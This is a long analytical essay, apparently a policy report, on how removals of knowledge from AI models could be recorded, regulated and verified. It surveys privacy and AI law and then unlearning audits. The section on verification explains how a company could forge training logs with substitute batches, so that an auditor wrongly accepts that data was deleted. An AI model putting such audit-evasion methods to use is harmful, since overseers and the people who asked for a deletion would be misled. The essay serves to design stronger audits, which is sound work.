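Whether confidential inspection protects the public depends on the inspector. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can find out. An agency that breaks codes may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian also cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. By Soghoian's account, the experts who know the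 details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak, so confidential inspection can silence the people best able to tell whether the inspector is right.

An opening date would help more here than it does with privacy. Once most systems have moved to the new standards, publishing the methods should do much less harm, although someone could still use them to read old messages they had intercepted and stored. The company and the inspector could agree in advance to open the entry at that point. A recipe for a toxin has no such date, because it will probably be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now.

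### Trade secrets and gaming

AI companies already keep much of their pre-training secret for competitive reasons, as Biderman said. A company may have spent a lot of money finding out which documents its filter should catch and where to set the threshold, and competitors could copy the result if it were published. Its forget set might also reveal what data it had bought or collected. These are reasons to withhold the details of a method, but they hardly apply to the subject, date and purpose of a removal. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it named the subject but not the technique.

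An inspector could see the records that stay confidential. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant deletion requests, partly because it gives the company a defensible record for audits. Auditors can use such a record without the company publishing it. However, companies have an interest in calling things trade secrets, so the inspector would need the power to reject that label.

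The worry that people would game the filter is more convincing. Anyone who knew the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* could write about a forbidden subject using only one of the listed terms, and the document would pass straight into the training data. A company could avoid this by publishing the rule and its error rate while keeping the terms secret.

Google publishes the questions it asks about each delisting request and some of the factors that count for or against it. For example, it tends to favour delisting old convictions that the law treats as spent. Some people clearly try hard to exploit the process. Search Engine Land reports that law firms and reputation management agencies were prominent among the 1,000 most active requesters, and Google has had to remove automated spam requests from its figures. Google still refused to delist nearly half of the addresses it ruled on, so knowing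 the criteria doesn't guarantee success. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the successful requests were misleading.

Website owners can also get around the rules. One of the complaints in the Swedish case concerned an article that reappeared on the same site at a new address after a delisting request. Because Google handled requests by exact address, the complainant had to file another one, which Google granted two days later. Datainspektionen feared that notices would encourage owners to do this, though it didn't establish that a notice had prompted this republication. Google could have made the second request unnecessary by applying its decisions to identical copies, and that rule would work just as well if it were public.

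### When an entry's existence is sensitive

All of these replies work only if the company can admit that an entry exists, and sometimes even that reveals too much. If a company reports one privacy removal for a politician in Malta in the past three months, journalists can ask its chatbot about each Maltese politician and look for a suspicious gap. Reporting once a year for the whole of Europe would make this much harder, but it would also make the figures less informative. Sealing or hashing entries could hide their contents, but readers might still draw conclusions from the number of entries and their dates.

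For dangerous knowledge, the existence of an entry can be the most useful clue. A team looking for a weakness in some form of encryption doesn't know whether one exists, so it has much better reason to continue once two companies announce that they have found such weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to accept that risk, because the people relying on the encryption could protect themselves by replacing it. The public can do little to protect itself against a new way of spreading a toxin, so the case for admitting that such an entry exists is much weaker.

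A company could leave such an entry out of its public totals and show it only to an inspector. The public could still know who the inspector was, who appointed them and what rules allowed a company to hide an entry completely. But a vaccine researcher who kept getting poor answers from the model could not find out whether there was a decision to contest.

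## The view that existing law already gives enough accountability

People who hold the third view doubt that a new register would add much to what the law already requires. Someone who wants personal information removed from a model can insist on an answer under privacy law. Regulators can ask for a company's technical files, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy whole models. Separate removal records might only add paperwork and another store of sensitive material to protect. Hardly anyone has argued this about unlearning in particular, so the case for it is largely an inference from laws written for other problems.

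### What the GDPR gives the person who asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports this view best. A landlord might ask an AI company to make its chatbot forget that a court once fined them for evicting tenants illegally. Article 17 entitles people to erasure on several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. But the company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, public health or a legal claim. It can also refuse if it needs the data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, but only if erasure would seriously impair that work or make it impossible.

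Article 12 gives the company a month to tell the landlord what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complicated. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and explain that the landlord can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. If it agrees, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Article 5(2) also makes the company responsible for showing that it complied, so it has good reason to keep its correspondence with the landlord. Article 30 requires a written record of how the company processes personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of data and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasing each kind. Those time limits resemble a retention schedule, but Article 30 doesn't require a list of what the company has actually erased, and only the authority can demand to see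 the record.

The landlord is therefore in a fairly strong position. The weakness is that Article 12 requires a company to give reasons for refusing a request but not for granting one. A company that grants requests too easily avoids having to explain itself and face a possible complaint. Companies don't always grant them, as Google's many refusals of delisting requests show, but when they do, nobody else is entitled to an explanation.

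### How the GDPR applies to a model

These rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which advises national data protection authorities, says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from the weights or obtain it, even by accident, by querying the model. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the company's measures worked, it can conclude that the company has failed its duty of accountability.

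The opinion lists the documents that authorities should ideally check. They include risk assessments, advice from the company's data protection officer, records of the measures taken at every stage of the model's life to keep personal data out of it, and test reports covering who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly and with what results. A removal record for personal data could reuse much of this list. However, the listed tests are meant to detect data that remains in the model, and someone contesting a removal would also need to know what else the model had lost.

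The EDPB's opinion mentions unlearning only as something a company might offer beyond its legal duties. For instance, a company could let people report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the company can try out unlearning techniques. The opinion also mentions training methods that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but it doesn't settle whether suppression would satisfy Article 17.

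If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, or even the model. The opinion suggests weighing the risks to the people in the data, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. This list is open-ended but doesn't mention the model's users. Elsewhere the opinion acknowledges that AI can help people get information and education, but it treats this as a benefit for authorities to consider, so people can't demand it.

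Most of the contested removals would fall outside the GDPR. It protects living people's personal data, so it has little to do with a toxin recipe, the plot of a novel or a massacre whose victims are dead.

### What the EU AI Act puts on file

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of removal because its rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the models contain. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for its rules on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the changes didn't suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation, according to the law firm White & Case's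 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Signatories must update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. They must also keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, which is longer than US federal agencies must keep their information about destroyed records. This requirement covers only the documents, so the developer can still delete the old checkpoint.

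Some of this documentation should cover material that a developer left out or removed. Annex XI of the Act requires a description of how the developer curated its training data, and gives cleaning and filtering as examples. The code's separate safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, lists filtering training data among the safety measures that developers may need to report.

The code's documentation form has no obvious separate entry for removing knowledge from a finished model. It has one entry for the main stages of training, with a recommended length of 400 words, and another for the reasons behind key design choices, with a recommended length of 200. A developer could mention unlearning in the first and justify it in the second. But those 200 words have to cover all the key choices in training a large model, which leaves little room to explain what the model was meant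 to forget, and the developer decides which choices were key.

The form also calls for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. For a downloadable model, this could be a secure hash, a short code that is computed from the model's files and changes if anyone alters them. An unexpected new hash would show that the model had been edited, but not what the edit was about. For an online service, the company can give a web address, but this can stay the same however often the company changes the model. The check works best for open-weight models, whose versions anyone can already compare.

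Few people can read the completed form. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must request specific items and state its legal basis and purpose, and officials must keep what they receive confidential. The Commission's code only encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form.

Businesses that build on a model receive part of the documentation, but not the entries on training stages and the reasons for them. They can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days. A company that sells a virology tutor could therefore ask why the underlying model had stopped answering certain questions, but its students could not.

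The public has to rely on the training-data summary, where a filter on lawful material fits only in an optional box.

The Act may also lead to more removals. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, identify six ways in which unlearning could help companies comply with it:

- improving accuracy, for example by removing outdated or mislabelled data;
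- reducing bias;
- resisting attacks that extract confidential data;
- undoing "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data;
- preventing other risky outputs;
- respecting copyright.

They warn that the law is unclear on several of these uses and that the techniques often aren't good enough yet. If the techniques become good enough, a company could have a sound legal reason for a removal that its users never hear about.

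### Deletion orders and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In one of its best-known cases, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The company had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had built with those photos and confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against the diet company WW International, which it accused of collecting children's data without their parents' permission.

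The Everalbum case is better documented publicly than any removal by an AI developer described so far. The FTC published its allegations and the order, and took public comments for 30 days before making the settlement final. But such orders follow an alleged breach of the law. A company that removes lawful knowledge by choice or at a customer's request gives the FTC no reason to get involved unless it also misleads people about the removal.

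Destroying a general chatbot's whole model to deal with one person's data would also be drastic. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should fit the seriousness of the harm, and they present targeted unlearning as an alternative to full deletion. They also warn that an incomplete technical fix could replace real accountability.

California's privacy law lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. Since January 2025 the law has recognized that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. But the law excludes publicly available information, so it probably doesn't cover much of what a model learned from the open web.

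California's record-keeping rules come close to the compromise between secrecy and openness that Google's published totals suggest. Businesses must keep records of deletion requests and their responses for two years. Those that handle the data of at least ten million Californians a year must also publish how many requests they received, granted and refused. The law also lets businesses keep a confidential record of deletion requests for limited purposes, such as making sure they don't later sell the data.

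A second Californian law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. The duty applies again when they substantially change a system, including by retraining or fine-tuning it. Of the laws compared here, this one comes closest to requiring a public record of filtered material. But the summary only has to be "high-level", so a developer might comply by writing that it removed unsafe content to make the model safer.

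AB 2013 could conceivably cover unlearning too. Methods such as gradient ascent train the model on the forget set, so a strict reader could argue that the forget set is training data and belongs in the summary. No court seems to have considered this argument, and developers would probably resist it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a rule that would work well for knowledge removed from models. Developers of the most powerful models must publish certain safety documents, but may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they withheld and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The rule applies only to the documents, and no similar rule seems to exist for removing knowledge from a model.

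### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its last term as "police yourselves".

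The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

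None of the dated commitments that Stan lists mentions removals. An auditor examining safety controls could reasonably ask whether a filter on biological weapons works, and might look at the blocklist and the test results. The auditor would have little reason to ask whether the filter also removed some ordinary immunology from the model, and even less reason to ask about a historical event removed to please a government. The commitments also include no promise to make the auditors' findings public.

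### Who can demand, know and object

| Law or commitment | Who may demand a removal | Who must be told | Who may object | What record survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person the data is about; a data protection authority | That person, and usually anyone the company gave the data to | That person, if the company refuses; the company, if an authority orders it | Compliance files, which an authority can inspect |
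| EU AI Act and its code | The European Commission, in cases of serious risk | The AI Office, if it asks; businesses that use the model, in part | Anyone can report a suspected breach, but a removal may not be one | Old documentation, for ten years from the model's release; a public training-data summary |
| FTC deletion orders | The FTC | The FTC, by sworn statement in Everalbum's case | The company; the public can comment on some settlements | Published allegations and order |
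| California's privacy law | The person who supplied the data | That person, and companies that received the data | That person, if refused; anyone can report a suspected breach | Request files for two years; yearly totals from the largest businesses |
| California's AB 2013 | Nobody | The public, in general terms | Nobody has a specific right | A summary on the developer's website |
| White House accord | Nobody, under the dated commitments | Possibly the auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Possibly audit files, with no promise to publish them |

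The first two columns support the third view fairly well for a person who wants their own data removed. Support is much weaker in the column on objections, which contains almost nothing for people who want the knowledge to stay.

### The people who lose knowledge

If the AI company agrees to the landlord's request, a tenants' association that uses the chatbot to check on landlords loses a warning about this one. Article 17 allows the company to refuse in order to protect freedom of information, so in principle it should consider people like these tenants. If it doesn't, they can do little about it, because the GDPR gives the right to complain to people whose own data is at issue, in this case the landlord.

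Lawyers call this a problem of standing, meaning that a court will hear only people who have a sufficient stake of their own. CREW and its fellow plaintiffs could challenge the destruction of the immigration detention files because public records law bound the National Archives. The tenants have no comparable law to rely on, and neither does a researcher who can't repeat an experiment because a model has changed, or a community whose history has disappeared from a model. A survivor of a massacre could use the GDPR to correct a false statement about themselves, but probably couldn't use it to make a chatbot mention the massacre.

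A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services gives consumers some protection when a company changes a service during their contract. The company generally needs a valid reason stated in the contract, and must inform the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must describe it in advance and let them cancel. Applying these rules to unlearning is an inference. A subscriber who pays for a chatbot to study virology might have a good case if it lost its knowledge of the subject. If it lost only its knowledge of one court case, the company would probably call the change minor. Because the directive protects consumers, it wouldn't help a university with a business contract.

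### Whether a company owes the public any content

Defenders of existing law can answer that these people have no rights because a private company never owed them any particular content. American law especially protects a publisher's choice of what to include. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. Courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech, but a law that forced a developer to keep a certain account of history would face similar objections.

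Letting readers force a company to keep knowledge in a model would also be dangerous in practice, because somebody would have to decide which knowledge to protect. A government with that power could protect its own propaganda as easily as the history of a massacre. A right to object to removals could also force a landlord who wants an old conviction removed from a model to argue about it with strangers.

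This is a convincing argument against a right to particular content, but a weaker one against telling people what a company has removed. The 2019 directive lets a company change its service as long as it informs its customers, and AB 2013 requires developers to explain how they modified their data but doesn't tell them what data to include. Neither law makes a company keep anything. Users' usual remedy against a private company is to switch to a competitor, but they can't use it if they don't know that anything has changed.

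Lawmakers could narrow the gap without creating a new register. The EU's public training-data summary could list the broad subjects of lawful material that the developer filtered out or later removed, with reasons, and be updated for each release. It would need exceptions for private requests and dangerous details. Readers would then learn about the broadest removals, but nobody would be obliged to answer their objections.

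## The view that a removal must be proved, not only recorded

A public log, a sealed file and a regulator's questionnaire all depend on the company giving a true account of what it did to its model. People who hold the fourth view don't think that is enough. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) point out that unlearning takes computing time and can make a model worse, so a dishonest company might only pretend to do it. An honest company can also be wrong, because an unlearning procedure may finish without errors and still leave the knowledge in place.

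Removing knowledge from a model is harder to prove than destroying paper records. A witness can say whether a records office burned forty boxes, but nobody can see a fact being removed from a model's weights. The substitutes for a witness are a proof that the company ran an agreed procedure and a test of how the model behaves afterwards.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can't tell from the new weights whether the deleted text helped to produce them. At each training step, the algorithm computes how each example in a batch would change the weights, and applies the average change. Quite different batches can have almost the same average, so the same weights could have come from different data.

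They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder hands over an identical spare from somebody else and leaves the castle unchanged. Even when no two bricks match, a builder who paints well can make a spare look like the borrowed one.

Suppose the weight changes from single examples have a total variance of σ². The average change over a batch of b examples then has a variance of σ²/b, and the chance that it falls further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that chance is at most 10 percent for a batch of 1,000 examples and 0.1 percent for a batch of 100,000. Nearly all large batches drawn from the same kind of data therefore change the weights in about the same way, so one can replace another. Thudi and colleagues proved that as batches grow, the probability of finding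 a substitute for every step of a fixed-length training run approaches 1.

This also undermines training logs. In a method called proof of learning, a company can save its checkpoints and list the batch it used at each step. An auditor repeats each step and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between computers. The method was meant to catch people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it, since they have only the final weights and would have to invent the whole training history. A company that wants to fake a deletion already has the true history and only needs to find substitutes for the batches that contained the deleted item.

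Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the batch whose result was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 0.000001. Even when the substitutes came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001. They then had a log of training without the image to go with the unchanged weights.

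Making the log impossible to alter doesn't solve the problem, because the company can write a second log. A rule allowing the company to train only once might help, but would be hard to enforce. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it used a particular procedure, which must be one that outsiders can audit.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) partly answers this by proving that only a tiny share of possible data could serve as a forgery, and that the share shrinks quickly as the auditor's tolerance gets stricter. It also cites tests in which forged batches usually left larger errors than the ordinary noise of training. An auditor with a strict tolerance might therefore catch many forgeries. But a forger searches for a good substitute instead of picking one at random, and a duplicate of the deleted text is a perfect substitute. Thudi and colleagues admit that their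 attack may not pass every kind of check, and they expect an arms race between forgers and auditors.

The experiments didn't include language models. Forging is probably hard for an address that appears once on the web, because few other texts would change the weights in the same way, but it should be easy for a fact that thousands of pages repeat. The problem matters less to someone who wants an address removed from a chatbot, because they can at least ask the chatbot for it. It matters more to a novelist who objects to any use of a book, whatever the model now outputs about it, because the novelist needs evidence about the training itself.

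### Certified removal

Another approach is to prove in advance that a removal procedure gives practically the same result as retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this certified removal. If P is the distribution of models from the procedure and Q the one from exact retraining, the removal is (ε, δ)-certified when, for every set T of possible models,

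P(T) ≤ e^ε·Q(T) + δ

Q(T) ≤ e^ε·P(T) + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely any result can be under one distribution than under the other. If ε is 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 1.1, and if ε is 1, it is about 2.7. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. When both are zero, the removal is exact.

It isn't enough for the new weights to be close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which each training example has its own weight, which is zero if the example was never there. A removal might shrink the weight to 0.001, but anyone who sees that nonzero weight knows that the example was once in the data.

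Their method therefore adds a random term to the loss during the original training. When a deletion request arrives, it calculates a single corrective step that moves the weights to roughly where retraining would have put them. The random term hides the small error that remains. This error shrinks as the training set grows, but in the worst case it adds up across removals, so ten removals can leave ten times the error of one. A record that relied on such a certificate would have to include the number of removals the company had already made under it.

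Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, so that retraining has one definite result, and deep networks don't have such a loss. The corrective step also uses a table with a row and a column for every weight, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) works with statistical estimates fitted to a table of data, and its guarantee may fail altogether for a small share of datasets.

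A company could avoid the need for removal by training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect the model. But Guo and colleagues noted that most models trained this way lose a good deal of accuracy.

Without a certificate, developers of large models have to rely on test results. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) considers these results helpful but not enough on their own where privacy is at stake. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that auditors generally can't check a definition based on retraining, because the retrained model needed for comparison is unknown. It proposes a statistical criterion that auditors could test instead.

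Even a valid certificate describes what a procedure would do if somebody ran it. It doesn't show that the company did.

### Cryptographic proofs

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a protocol to fill that gap. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company publishes hashes of its model, its training data and its list of deleted items, so that it can't swap any of them unnoticed.
2. It publishes a mathematical proof that the model came from that data through an agreed training procedure.
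3. When somebody asks for a deletion, it runs an agreed unlearning procedure, proves that it did so, and gives the person a proof that their item is on the deleted list.
4. With every later update, it proves that no item on the list has returned to the training data.

The fourth step is necessary because the company could otherwise prove the deletion once and put the item back a week later. The person who asked for the deletion doesn't need to see the model or anyone else's data.

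Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the secrecy further in *zkUnlearner*. Their proofs cover retraining with a hidden mask that blanks out the deleted items, or only parts of them, such as the faces in a set of photographs. Outsiders learn neither which items the company deleted nor how many. This would meet some of the privacy objections to a public log, because the public could check that a company had kept its promise without seeing what it had promised to remove.

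A proof of computation doesn't prevent forging by itself, because a company can carefully choose a substitute batch and then truthfully prove that it trained on that batch. Wang and colleagues therefore use publicly checkable random numbers to pick the batches. They also require the company to prove how similar each remaining item's effect is to that of the deleted item, so that near-duplicates raise a warning. The warning doesn't prove fraud because, as Eisenhofer and colleagues point out, an honest user may have supplied the same data. This is a serious limitation for facts that appear all over the web.

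The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. On a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, Eisenhofer and colleagues took about four and a half minutes to prove the training of a model on 100 examples of ten numbers each. Proving the deletion of ten examples took almost five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with a form of gradient ascent. The largest network they tried had four hidden neurons and about fifty weights, and proving its training took 24 minutes. Large language models have billions of weights and learn from trillions of words. Better proof systems will reduce these times, but the gap is enormous. The protocol in *zkUnlearner* also proves a complete retraining, which most unlearning methods exist to avoid.

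Secure hardware would take less computation. A special chip can run the removal procedure and sign a statement of what it ran, but everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention that such chips have limited memory and are vulnerable to attacks that extract their secrets.

Proofs have a further limit that faster computers won't remove. If the agreed procedure is gradient ascent, even a perfect proof shows only that the company ran gradient ascent. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether it still holds the knowledge or has lost far more than anyone intended.

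### Checking the test with exact retraining

The usual test is membership inference, a way of guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The tester gives each text a score, often based on how well the model predicts it, and compares the texts the company says it removed with texts the model never saw. The result, called the AUC, is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't distinguish the groups, while values near 0 or 1 mean it separates them easily. Researchers commonly treat a result near 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten the texts.

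Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, asked whether a model that had never trained on the texts would score 0.5. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts each, with 200 in the forget set and 800 in the retain set. They then fine-tuned each original model again on the retain set alone. This exact retraining ensured that the 200 texts had not been used for fine-tuning. They did this three times with different random draws, and for two collections of texts used to test membership inference, ArxivMIA (research paper abstracts) and BookMIA (book passages).

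Before the main runs, Gulati and Wunder decided to trust the test only if the retrained models scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on average. The models met this condition on ArxivMIA, where Llama scored 0.474 and Qwen 0.473, but not on BookMIA, where they scored 0.122 and 0.257. By the usual interpretation, the BookMIA scores would mean that the models still contained strong traces of texts they had never been fine-tuned on, so the test would have judged a perfect deletion to be a failure.

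The likely cause was the choice of comparison texts. BookMIA groups books by whether a model probably saw them in pre-training, and the two groups contain different kinds of books. All the texts used for fine-tuning came from one group and the comparison texts came from the other, so the test was partly measuring the difference between the books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison texts with unused ones from the same group as the forget set, the result for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

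They made this repair after seeing the problem, and only for one of the two models, so it is good evidence about that case but weak evidence about BookMIA in general. The BookMIA passages were also longer, and nearly all of them hit the length limit, which may have contributed. A simpler check, running the same comparison before any fine-tuning, would not have revealed the problem, because it gave about 0.46 on both collections, which looks normal.

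A reader can learn very little from a line such as "membership test: 0.49, passed" in a removal record without also knowing which texts the company used for comparison and what a retrained model scored against them.

### Damage that looks like forgetting

A broken model can also get a good membership score. If a model produces gibberish about everything, its output is no different for forgotten texts than for unseen ones, so the score is near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each unlearned model to meet several conditions at once.

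| Condition | Threshold | Problem it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 | The forgotten texts still stand out |
| Targeted shift, forget set | At least half the change that exact retraining causes | The method hardly did anything |
| Targeted shift, retain set | No more than a fifth of that change, in either direction | The method changed everything, not only its target |
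| Utility | Perplexity at most 10 percent higher, on retained and on unseen texts | The model got worse in general |
| Valid run | No numerical breakdown during training | The training itself failed |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The targeted shift compares the effect of unlearning with the effect of retraining:

TSF = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (forget-set loss after retraining − forget-set loss before)

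Suppose the loss on the forget set is 2.0 before the removal, 2.4 after exact retraining and 2.3 after unlearning. The shift from unlearning is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of the shift from retraining, which passes. If the loss on the retain set also rises from 2.00 to 2.09, its shift is 0.09/0.4 = 0.225, which fails, even though perplexity on that set rises by only 9 percent.

Gulati and Wunder tested three approximate methods on ArxivMIA with Llama: gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO with a retain term, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Exact retraining passed every condition in all three runs, but no configuration of the approximate methods did. Gradient ascent changed too little when weak and damaged the model when strong.

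One series tested gradient ascent at seven strengths. Four of them gave an average membership score inside the accepted band, but they also damaged the model, raising perplexity on the retained texts to between 13 times and 49 million times its original value. A company that reported only the membership score could have certified all four as successful removals.

Averages were misleading too. At one strength, the averages over three runs met the conditions for shift and utility, but only one of the three models met both, and none met the membership condition. A company deploys a single model, so its record should give the results for that model.

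They also checked how much the measurements shift when nothing is deleted. Repeating the original fine-tuning with fresh randomness produced almost no shift. A routine update on 200 new texts produced a shift of 0.13 on ArxivMIA and 0.06 on BookMIA, so ordinary maintenance can look like a small part of a deletion. An auditor who compares a model from March with one from September would need a list of every update in between.

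### How often a detector is wrong

An auditor might also want to know which texts a company removed, for example to check that it removed only what it listed. Gulati and Wunder tested several detectors for this, with exact retraining as the removal method. One of the best measured how much the loss on each text had changed between the old model and the new one. The two best detectors had AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999, close to the perfect score of 1.

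But most texts in a real collection will not be deleted ones. Let π be the share of texts that the company deleted, t the share of deleted texts that the detector flags, and f the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one text in 101 is a deleted one, a detector that flags 98% of deleted texts and 1% of the others will flag, on average, 0.98 deleted texts and one other text for every 101 it checks. Its precision is just under 0.5, meaning about half of its flags are wrong. For the two best detectors, Gulati and Wunder put precision at that rate of deletion between 0.365 and 0.793. They calculated these figures from error rates in a more balanced sample and didn't measure them in practice. Still, the figures are a good reason not to accuse a company of an undisclosed deletion because of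 one flag. A detector like this is more useful for choosing which texts to examine by hand.

The study is small, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights and only three runs of each experiment. Its fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. It evaluated only some configurations of three methods, so it doesn't show that those methods always fail. Its thresholds are practical choices without a statistical derivation. A score inside the band shows only that one particular test found nothing, and a stronger attack might succeed.

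The approach suits knowledge that a company added by fine-tuning, because the company can afford to repeat that step. If it can afford to do so for every request, it can deploy the retrained model. Otherwise it can retrain for a sample of requests to check its test, and use a cheaper method for the rest. For knowledge from pre-training, even a few retraining runs could cost more than a company will pay. Gulati and Wunder accept that an audit without such runs can't provide the same level of evidence.

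### Evidence from the gap between two models

Tiwary and colleagues start from what a company owes the person who asked for a deletion. They propose using the gap in log-probability between the old and new models as evidence of the deletion. They scored eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: whether this gap separates the forget set from the retain set, whether the model forgets what it should, whether it keeps the rest, and whether it avoids leakage, which occurs when an outsider who reads only the model's answers can tell which questions touch on deleted data. None of the methods met all four.

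In the main comparison, which used the TOFU benchmark's invented authors, ten of the eleven methods failed to keep enough of the knowledge that was meant to be retained. The exception trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know" about the forgotten authors, and those answers reveal the deletion. In a larger model with 8 billion weights, several methods kept nearly all of the retained knowledge, but most of those had serious leakage. After RMU, for instance, the model still supplied 99 percent of the expected details about the authors it was meant to remember, but the method did poorly on leakage.

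Tiwary and colleagues tried four versions of the gap and reported whichever worked best for each method. Gulati and Wunder, by contrast, fixed their thresholds before the main runs. For one of the methods Tiwary and colleagues tested, three versions separated the texts perfectly and the fourth ranked them in reverse. An auditor should insist that the company choose its measure before testing.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. A model that was never trained on a text may still assign it a fairly high probability, because similar texts exist. But when the gap is weak, Tiwary and colleagues use extra training that aims for a fixed size, regardless of how a retrained model would behave. Only the company holds the two models, so the person who requested the removal still has to trust the company or an auditor.

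The proposed remedy for leakage is a sampler in which the original model drafts every answer and the unlearned model only screens the drafts. When the sampler rejects a draft, it bans the telling words and has the original model try again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the sampler returns the draft with the smallest gap, even though it also failed the check.

This sampler, combined with extra training where the gap was weak, improved the largest model's average results on TOFU on all four criteria. On a benchmark of news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the forgotten and retained articles shared many names and phrases and the system rejected ordinary answers.

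Because the deleted data stays in the deployed system, an accurate removal record would list it as withheld. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the artificially widened gap to extract the data that people wanted deleted. They advise against using the technique for open-weight models without other safeguards.

### What a provable record would contain

If the law allowed only proven removals, companies would currently have few options besides exact retraining. That would be reasonable for a hospital that fine-tuned a small model on patients' letters. It would be a bad rule for someone whose home address a large chatbot is giving out today, because an unproven suppression is better than waiting for the next full training run. The sworn statement that the FTC demanded from Everalbum is a possible middle course, since it provides no technical proof but exposes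 the company to legal penalties if it lies.

Proof of a removal can't replace the rest of the record. A company could prove beyond doubt that it had removed all knowledge of a massacre from its model without revealing who asked for the removal or why.

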